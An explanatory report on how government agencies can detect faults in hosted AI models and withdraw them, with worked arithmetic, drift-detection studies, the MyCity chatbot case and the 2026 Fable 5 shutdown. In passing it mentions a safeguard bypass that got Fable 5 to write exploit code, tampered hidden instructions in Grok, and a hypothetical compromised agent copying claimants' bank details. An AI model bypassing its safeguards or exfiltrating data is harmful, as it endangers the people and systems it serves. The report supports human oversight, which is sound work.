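# Designing government AI deployments so a misbehaving model can be withdrawn quickly

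## What a government AI deployment consists of and what it means to withdraw a model

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to summarise case files, draft letters, answer the public's questions and recommend decisions on benefits. Each use relies on a model, a trained component that turns an input, such as a claimant's file, into an output, such as a draft decision letter. A deployment consists of the model and the servers, software, data, written instructions and staff used with it for a particular task. Withdrawing a model means ending the agency's reliance on it, temporarily or permanently. An agency may have to do this because the model starts giving wrong answers, an attacker gets control of it, or the company that supplies it cuts off access. How quickly the agency can withdraw the model depends largely on arrangements it made before anything went wrong.

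The United States publishes a yearly count of federal AI uses. The latest, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House budget office) released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec puts the rise since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. They differ because GovExec starts from 1,757 uses and Brookings from a total that its percentage implies was a little over 2,100. Even the lower figure overstates the growth. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA, that figure falls to roughly 50%.

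Not every entry in the inventory is a running system. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 entries, about half, as in deployment or on trial, and FedScoop found that agencies had already retired about 9%. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need only certify that they use common commercial products, unless the use is high-impact. This leaves a large gap, as more than three quarters of the biggest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official speaking at a conference.

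Brookings counts 445 uses as high-impact. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) explains that the term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or similarly significant effects. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow", and agencies used it to exclude 110 further uses. The number of deployments that influence decisions about people is therefore probably higher than 445.

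Canada opened a similar register in November 2025. Like the American inventory, it includes systems that institutions are still exploring (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in 42 institutions, 86% of them for internal use. Their main complaint is that the entries describe the technology but leave out the staff judgement and training that each system needs to work. Anyone planning to withdraw a system needs to know about that judgement and training too.

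### One request, from screen to recorded decision

Two British transparency records, both of small trials, give enough detail to follow a request through the layers of a deployment. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* covers software that 30 staff were using to write letters about criminal cases. *GOV.UK Chat*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), covers a chatbot that answers the public's questions about government services and was then being tested with up to 2,000 people.

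When a prosecution employee has to write a letter, they open the drafting tool, and the application behind it fetches the facts from the case management system. Fixed rules match the letter to a template and to a prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with the request. If the rules don't identify a template, the model chooses one.

GOV.UK Chat adds a search step. It first rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. It then searches an index of about 100,000 government web pages, split into about 700,000 pieces, and sends the closest matches to the model with the question. The team instructs the model to answer only from those pages. An agency may also place a gateway at this point, software that decides which model answers each request.

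The model usually runs on another company's servers. GOV.UK Chat uses Claude Sonnet 4, which the American company Anthropic supplies and Amazon hosts. For the prosecutors' tool, OpenAI supplies the model, Microsoft hosts it, and NTT Data, the integrator, built it into the agency's software. Counting the agency, four organisations are involved in producing one letter. Contractors are common in American deployments too. Brookings found them involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which the American inventory gives details.

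The next part of a deployment is the output and whatever checks it. GOV.UK Chat uses a language model again to check each answer's tone, quality and any advice in it, and shows the public only answers that pass. DSIT lists only Claude models for sorting the questions, writing the answers and checking them, so withdrawing Claude would disable all three functions at once. The prosecutors instead have staff review, amend and approve every letter. It is uncertain how long agencies can maintain such checks. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the US Agriculture Department doubts that the department can keep them up with fewer staff.

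The last layer of a deployment is its records. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months. The prosecutors' tool deletes its data once the letter is final, so investigators have less to work from if the model later turns out to have been wrong. American agencies may keep no records of some uses, because the National Archives exempts AI that an employee uses for "personal convenience" from retention rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

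| Layer | Who usually controls it | What someone can switch off there |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and application | Agency or integrator | One feature, such as a "draft letter" button |
| Instructions and retrieved documents | Agency or integrator | One prompt, template or document source |
| Gateway, if there is one | Agency or integrator | One model, for every application behind the gateway |
| Hosted model | Host and supplier | One version, one model everywhere, or all of a supplier's models |
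| Human check | Agency | Use of the model's output in a given kind of case |
| Recorded decision | Agency | Nothing, but the record shows which cases the model touched |

### Switching off a feature, a version, a model or a supplier

The smallest withdrawal removes one feature, such as the letter-drafting button in a case management system, and leaves the rest of the system running. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memorandum that governs federal AI, likewise applies its rules to the functions that depend on AI and not to the rest of the information system. It also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly.

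An agency can also withdraw a single version of a model if it knows which version it is using. GOV.UK Chat calls its model by an identifier that ends in a dated version number, 20250514. Fixing an application to a named version, called version pinning, keeps the model from changing without notice. The Crown Prosecution Service's record, however, lists the model as GPT-4 in one field and as GPT-4o, a different model, in another. An official ordered to stop using GPT-4 could not tell from the record whether the order applied.

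The supplier can go further and turn off a model for everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complied by disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and disputed that the technique justified a recall.

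The broadest kind of withdrawal removes everything a supplier makes. Early in 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the health department told staff it was "disabling enterprise Claude", which it had given to all of them only in December. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, removed Anthropic from its AI testing platform and purchasing schedule. Such a broad order also affects products that rely on several suppliers, such as Customs and Border Protection's document summaries, which used Anthropic as one of their vendors.

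These events show how widely and quickly a model can be switched off. Neither began with a model making mistakes in a government service, so they offer little evidence about how an agency would notice a fault.

### An invented benefits agency

No public source follows a single agency through the whole process, so an invented one will serve for the arithmetic. It receives 4,000 benefit claims each working day and employs 200 caseworkers. A model reads each file and drafts a decision, which a caseworker checks and signs. With the drafts, a caseworker clears 20 claims a day, and the agency keeps pace exactly:

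200 × 20 = 4,000 claims a day.

Without the model each caseworker clears 8:

200 × 8 = 1,600 claims a day.

The backlog then grows by 2,400 claims every working day. Bringing the model back stops the growth but doesn't clear the claims already waiting, because the agency has no spare capacity.

The volume is realistic. The US Department of Veterans Affairs processed 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, or about 12,000 per working day. Nevada's unemployment appeals use a similar working method. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes Google software that compares a hearing transcript with the law and earlier cases and recommends a decision, which a referee verifies. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals.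 Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch.

The invented agency's dependence on its model is on the high side, since going from 8 claims a day to 20 means cutting the time per claim by 60%. When the UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, caseworkers saved 23 minutes per case on reading transcripts. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) gives this as a 32% saving. If the agency's model saved only 32% of the time on a whole claim, staff could still clear 2,720 claims a day without it, and the backlog would grow by 1,280 a day. The example's harsher numbers are useful for planning because they show what happens to an agency that has cut its staffing to fit the model.

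### Rollback, substitution, fallback and isolation

Withdrawal by itself only takes something away. What the caseworkers do the next morning depends on what the agency has ready.

A rollback is a return to an earlier version of the same model or configuration. Suppose a new version of the benefits agency's model starts giving claimants the wrong deadline for appeals. The agency switches its application back to last month's version of the model and continues drafting. If an edit to the prompt caused the fault, restoring the old prompt is also a rollback, and the model stays the same.

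Substitution replaces the withdrawn model with a different one. In the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic's own products moved new sessions to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, another of the company's models. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own software got an error message and a request to update their integrations instead of a substitute model, according to a company notice that 9to5Mac reproduced.

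In a fallback, the service runs without an AI model, by hand, by fixed rules or at a reduced level. The Home Office used one on a small scale in its asylum trial. Specialists removed the 9% of AI summaries they found inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead under the usual process, according to a departmental answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. This was easy because the usual process still existed. GOV.UK Chat never had a manual predecessor, so its users would go back to searching the website.

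Isolation cuts a system off from networks, data and credentials because it may be compromised. Suppose the benefits agency also runs an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and access rights, and the agent begins copying claimants' bank details to an unknown address. Staff would block its connections and revoke its passwords before they knew whether the cause was the model, the software around it or a stolen login. Starting with substitution would be a mistake, because replacing the model wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen login.

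The agency may need several of these in turn during one incident. For example, it might isolate the agent on Monday, have staff send payment notices by hand until Thursday, and then switch to another model.

### The four parts of withdrawal time

Withdrawal time runs from the first fault to restored service, in four consecutive phases. Detection ends when someone responsible recognises the fault. Decision ends when a person with the authority to do so orders a stop. Disabling ends when the model has answered its last request. Restoration ends when the service is back to its normal standard, by whatever route.

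These parts can take very different amounts of time. Anthropic disabled its two models within hours, and Kahn (2026) was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Restoring Fable 5 took more than two weeks, until about 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A customer with another model ready could have restored its service much sooner. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that installing another model can be the easy part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* contrasts a swap that takes minutes with the far longer job of retraining staff.

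A fast off switch shortens only the disabling phase. Suppose the benefits agency's model develops a fault that leads to wrong decisions in 2% of claims even after the caseworkers' checks, or 80 a day. Staff need 60 working days to notice the pattern, managers take another 20 to order a stop, and the technicians need half a day to carry it out:

80 × (60 + 20 + 0.5) = 6,440 wrong decisions.

An instant switch would reduce the total to 6,400. Noticing the fault in 30 days instead of 60 would prevent 2,400 wrong decisions, sixty times as many as the switch would.

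Delays in restoring service do separate harm to people whose claims are still undecided. Ten working days without any model would leave 24,000 claims waiting. Knowing that stopping the model prevents 80 wrong decisions a day but delays 2,400 others, the manager who has to give the order may well ask for another week of evidence first. If a second model were ready, or a manual process could clear more than 8 claims per caseworker, stopping would delay fewer claims and the manager would have less reason to wait.

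## Grounds for withdrawal and how strong the evidence must be

How much evidence a manager needs before stopping a model depends on the reason for stopping it. A court order requires no measurement, but it can take weeks to tell whether a small rise in wrong decisions is due to chance. The table lists five grounds for withdrawal, the evidence for each and how soon that evidence tends to appear.

| Ground | What shows it | How soon |
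|---|---|---|
| Measured decline in accuracy | Staff recheck a sample of decisions and find more errors, or more appeals succeed | Days to weeks with regular checks, months through appeals |
| Unsafe or unlawful output | One output that a lawyer or specialist confirms | As soon as someone competent reads it |
| Suspected compromise | Unexpected connections or logins, altered instructions, a security warning | Minutes if someone is watching the logs, otherwise perhaps never |
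| A change the supplier made without notice | Different results on test questions that staff rerun on a schedule | Hours to days |
| Loss of legal or contractual permission | An order, a ruling, an expired contract or a failed compliance review | The day it takes effect |

A small decline in accuracy can take several days of checks to confirm. Suppose reviewers at the invented benefits agency recheck 100 finished decisions a day and normally find 5 wrong. A fault that adds 3 percentage points to the error rate would raise that to 8. One day with 8 errors is weak evidence of a fault, because 8 or more turn up by chance on about one day in eight. Over five days, the reviewers would expect 40 errors with the fault and 25 without it, and 40 or more would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. An agency without regular checks has to wait for complaints and appeals, which could easily take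 the 60 working days of the earlier example.

Withdrawal for unlawful output requires far fewer examples. One confirmed case of a chatbot advising a landlord to break housing law shows that the deployment can give illegal advice. Staff should still repeat the question several times. Models often answer the same question differently, so one correct answer on a retry doesn't rule out further illegal advice.

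Compromise is harder to recognise from a model's answers. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. Someone reading Grok's answers could not have told sabotage from carelessness. An agency that suspects an intruder or a deliberately poisoned model usually has to act before it can confirm the suspicion, because the damage may grow while staff investigate.

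An agency can lose permission to use a model that is working perfectly, as happened to the agencies told to stop using Claude in 2026. It can also lose permission through its own neglect. Under Vought's memorandum, an agency must end a high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements for testing, monitoring and human oversight, even if nobody has found an error. The memorandum also defines a "significant modification" as an update that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. That is a reasonable test of whether a supplier's unannounced change matters, although the agency has to notice the change first.

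### Faulty models and faulty surroundings

A deployment can get worse while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool, complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and reversed this on 7 April.
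- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later.

Customers who called the models directly, without this software, were unaffected. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect only when they ran a wider set of tests while deleting lines of the instructions one by one. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

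The servers can be at fault too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three hosting faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. At their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

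An agency can locate a fault by changing one component at a time. Suppose the benefits agency's letters start giving the wrong appeal deadline. Staff first send the question straight to the model, with a correct copy of the rules and without the agency's usual prompt. If the answer is right, they add back the prompt and then the documents the search step retrieves. An outdated web page among those documents would cause the same error in any model, so the agency would need to replace the page. Switching models would remove a working model without correcting the deadline.

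### Detecting changes in a hosted model

An agency that rents a model can't inspect it, but staff can keep asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that this idea became prominent in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Those were openly different versions, but researchers have since looked for changes in models whose names stay the same.

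Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small models, many of them only slightly different, and tested which methods could tell the copies from the originals. They scored each method by its AUC, roughly the probability that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Rerunning 100 fixed algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year if done hourly at GPT-4.1's prices. The team's own method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which shift after even tiny changes to the model. It scored 0.915 and would cost 14 cents a year on the same terms, but only 23% of the hosted models the team could reach return those probabilities.

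*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by several of the same researchers, avoids this problem. Its method finds inputs for which two next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model shifts the answer toward one of them. The method needs only the text of the answer, and it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year.

Both teams also monitored commercial services. In 2025 they checked 189 hosted models hourly for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. The 19 models that OpenAI hosted itself had none, while the four on Microsoft's Azure had two, so the choice of host may matter as much as the choice of model. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 hosted models appeared to change within 23 days. The host's public changelog confirmed that one of them had been redirecting requests to a different model, but most of the others remain inferences.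 When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Version pinning reduces this risk but does not remove it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026, and infers that the model was silently updated. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same dated version from June to December 2025 and found no change, so a pinned model may stay stable for months and then shift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes another hosted model that reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in every later run, although its name had not changed.

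These methods show that something changed, but not whether it got worse. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting the requests on which two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or referring the case to a person, and inspecting those requests. If the benefits agency reran 500 old claims and the recommendation changed on 20, caseworkers would have 20 files to read instead of 500. But they would miss a letter that still refuses the claim and now gives the wrong deadline, because the outcome is the same, so the content needs a separate check.

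An average score can hide serious errors. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. Average scores rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on all three sets of questions, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions, depending on the set. A benefits agency could see a similar decline on questions about deadlines. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking allowed small departures in format. An agency might be able to fix formatting faults like these in its own software and keep the model.

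Asking each question once is also unreliable. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had really changed, and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Kaplan therefore recommends first comparing a model with itself, to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed, and stating the smallest change the test could detect. With a modest number of questions, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

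Kaplan also trained two small models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. One of them could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training material was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment created this fault deliberately, so it can't show how often suppliers' updates cause it. Agencies still have good reason to test a model at the reasoning setting they actually use, and to test again if they lower that setting to save money.

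The statistical tests miss some changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests on compressed models, which a host might substitute to save money. None reliably caught the more lightly compressed copies of two of the three models, although the best test did detect hidden instructions. Anthropic's own tests missed the 2025 hosting faults. In a blog post titled *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the problem conversations. In both the 2025 and the 2026 episodes, users noticed the problems before the company's tests reproduced them. An agency should therefore treat complaints from caseworkers and the public as evidence, and collect and count them.

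### The MyCity chatbot

Evidence against New York City's MyCity chatbot was public for almost two years before the city withdrew it. The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions with information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it wrongly told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the chatbot also said employers could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

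Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a more prominent warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services. That December the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it still gave different answers to identical questions. The technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but it had excluded some of the questions people asked. When the auditors counted them all, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. If the city had promised to withdraw the chatbot when accuracy fell below 95%, the office and the auditors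 would have disagreed about whether it had to. Before launch, an agency needs to settle both the accuracy level that triggers withdrawal and how it will calculate accuracy.

User ratings were open to the same kind of dispute. Of 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 were dissatisfied, which is the auditors' figure of 71%. The office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all prompts, which gave about 2% but treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure has a weakness too, because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

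In late January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down, about 22 months after the first findings. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the cut. The evidence from 2024 led to the withdrawal only after a new administration began looking for savings.

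### A stopping rule

Vought's memorandum does not set a numerical threshold for how poorly high-impact AI must perform before an agency discontinues it. A manager can work one out by comparing the harm from stopping the system with the harm from continuing to use it.

Suppose the benefits agency suspects a fault that adds 3 percentage points of wrong decisions, or 120 a day. Each wrong decision costs $1,000, and each day of delay costs $15 per claim. If the fault is real, every day without the model saves

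120 × $1,000 = $120,000.

Stopping costs money whether or not the fault is real. Without the model the backlog grows by 2,400 claims a day, so 2,400 claims are waiting after one day, 4,800 after two and 7,200 after three. The delay from a stop of D days therefore costs

$15 × 2,400 × (1 + 2 + … + D) = $18,000 × D × (D + 1).

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. Stopping is cheaper on average when p × $120,000 × D is greater than the cost of the delay, which simplifies to

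p > 0.15 × (D + 1).

A one-day stop is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 0.30, and a three-day stop if it exceeds 0.60. A six-day stop would require a probability above 1, so on these figures even certainty would not justify it.

If the agency halves the growth of the backlog, for example with a better manual process, the threshold also halves, to 0.15 for one day and 0.30 for three. A narrower stop can lower it much further. If all the extra errors are in one type of claim that makes up a tenth of the caseload, the agency can withdraw the model from that type alone. The backlog then grows by 240 claims a day, the stop still prevents all 120 wrong decisions, and the one-day threshold falls to 0.03. The threshold is zero where stopping causes no delay, and MyCity was close to this because its users could go back to the city's website.

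The manager still has to estimate p, and test results can help. Suppose managers think there is a 10% chance that an update has broken the model's handling of appeal deadlines. They ask one test question about deadlines, with the error rates that Xu and Wu cite for single runs: it catches 58% of real changes and gives a false alarm 25% of the time. If the test raises an alarm, the probability of a fault becomes

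(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.20.

That probability is too low to justify a one-day stop. A second alarm, if its errors are independent of the first's, raises it to 0.37, which is enough. Rerunning a question takes seconds, so the manager has little reason to act on a single alarm or to wait another week.

The formula stops counting delay when the model comes back. At an agency with no spare capacity, the 7,200 claims left after a three-day stop would keep costing $108,000 a day, which within two days would cancel the saving from the stop even if the fault were certain. The threshold for longer stops is therefore too low unless the agency can clear the backlog quickly. The $1,000 figure, however, may make the threshold too high, because no later payment fully repairs the harm to a claimant who loses their home after a wrongful refusal.

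One might object that an agency shouldn't put a price on violations of people's rights. Faster service for others doesn't make up for unlawfully refusing someone a benefit they are entitled to. The objection is strongest when the errors fall mainly on one group, because an average cost per decision hides this concentration.

But claimants stuck in the backlog have rights too, and even a manager who refuses to put a dollar value on a wrong decision implies one by choosing when to stop the model. With the figures above, insisting on certainty before a one-day stop amounts to valuing a wrong decision at no more than $300. Federal policy accepts some weighing of this kind. Vought's memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations.

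The objection does justify an exception for output that is unlawful in itself, such as advice to discriminate. An agency that confirms such output should stop that use of the model without applying the formula. The formula is better suited to a suspected decline in accuracy, when nobody yet knows whether there is a fault.

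## Who may order a withdrawal

In the earlier example, managers at the benefits agency took 20 working days to order a stop after staff noticed the fault, and this delay led to 1,600 more wrong decisions. Managers may spend some of that time weighing the evidence, but they can also lose time because nobody knows who is allowed to act.

The duty to stop a model, the power to order a stop and the technical ability to carry it out can belong to different people or organisations. Someone has the duty if a law, rule or contract obliges them to act, the power if others must obey their order, and the ability if they control a working switch. Suppose a federal rule obliges the benefits agency to stop a model that fails its tests, but only its deputy head may sign the order. The integrator's engineers control the software that sends claims to the model, and the supplier can turn the model off for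 all its customers. If the deputy head is on leave for a week and has no stand-in, the agency may break the rule for that week even though the engineers could stop the model in a minute.

### The rules for US civilian agencies

Under Vought's memorandum M-25-21, an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that falls short of the minimum requirements, but the memorandum doesn't name the official who orders this. Only the chief AI officer can let such a use continue by waiving a requirement, and the officer can't delegate that decision. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, certify every year that it is still valid, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

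The memorandum sets no time limit for completing a stop and requires neither a drill nor a standby model. It requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a fail-safe could argue that this wording does not require it to add one. Small pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it only encourages intelligence agencies to follow the high-impact rules.

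An agency can fill some of these gaps itself by making it easier to stop a model than to restart it. M-25-21 already tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a use, and the official who does so must sign the impact assessment. That official is a natural choice to have the power to stop the model. The benefits agency could also let any shift supervisor pause the model for a day, and require the chief AI officer's signature to restart it. To limit the disruption from a mistaken pause, the agency might let supervisors stop the model only for the type of claim in which they saw the fault.

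Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, and its article *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some had complied, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. FedScoop found that the Energy Department had reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. This may well be correct for a general office assistant, whose output is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassification also removes the duty to stop, and each agency decides whether to reclassify its own systems.

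The boundary is uncertain in hiring too. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both can be right only if the people who read the AI's evaluation actually reach their own judgments.

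OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21. Its list of memoranda up to early March 2026 contains no successor. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an OMB memorandum on that list, tells agencies to check open-source language models against M-25-21 before using them. A presidential directive of June 2026 also cites M-25-21 as a model for other rules.

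Orders to stop can also come from outside the agency, as the president's instruction to stop using Claude did. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can order civilian agencies to disconnect a compromised product.

### The European Union and Canada

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to stop an AI system among several parties. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits.

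| Article | Who it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt |
| 20 | The supplier | It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to believe breaks the Act |
| 26 | The agency using the system | It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay |
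| 79 | The national regulator | It can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days |

Article 26 also requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A European agency that follows the Act should therefore have someone with the authority to stop a system and a button for doing so. M-25-21 requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" but does not explicitly require that the overseer have the authority to stop a system.

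The regulator's deadline is much less useful in an emergency. If the regulator gave the benefits agency the full 15 working days, the agency's model could produce another 1,200 wrong decisions before the agency had to stop it. Article 26 matters more because it requires the agency to act on its own suspicion.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for benefits systems and others on the same list. Under the original text, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. A European agency should check which date applies to its system before relying on any of these articles.

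Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, unlike M-25-21, requires contingency plans or a backup in case an automated system becomes unavailable. This requirement applies to systems in the two highest of the directive's four impact levels. An official who knows that a backup exists has less reason to hesitate before ordering a stop.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had the power to order Anthropic to stop two of its models, and Anthropic was able to stop them. Public bodies that used the models had no say in whether they were stopped.

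Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for general use, has filters that block requests for help with potentially harmful hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

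Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban on access by foreign nationals covered even those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. It also cut off Americans because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

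Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last responded just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. That period includes Anthropic's decision as well as the technical work, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Even so, a supplier with a binding order and direct control of its models took most of an evening to stop one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

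Public bodies lost access too. Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) could no longer use Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although one person familiar with the matter said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, TechSpot reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Project Glasswing and then told it would get no access. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

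Some users kept access to Mythos Preview, an older model that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the directive apparently didn't settle which of these organisations could continue, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it was choosing. A government order can thus leave important decisions to the supplier, and an agency may not know in advance how the supplier will make them.

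Little is publicly known about how these bodies worked in the meantime. An agency could have switched to Opus 4.8, the model recommended in Willison's error message, but Greenberg Traurig warns customers to check first whether their own policies, data rules and validation procedures allow the change. The firm also advises them to look for hidden connections to the suspended model, and to record when access ended and which model replaced it.

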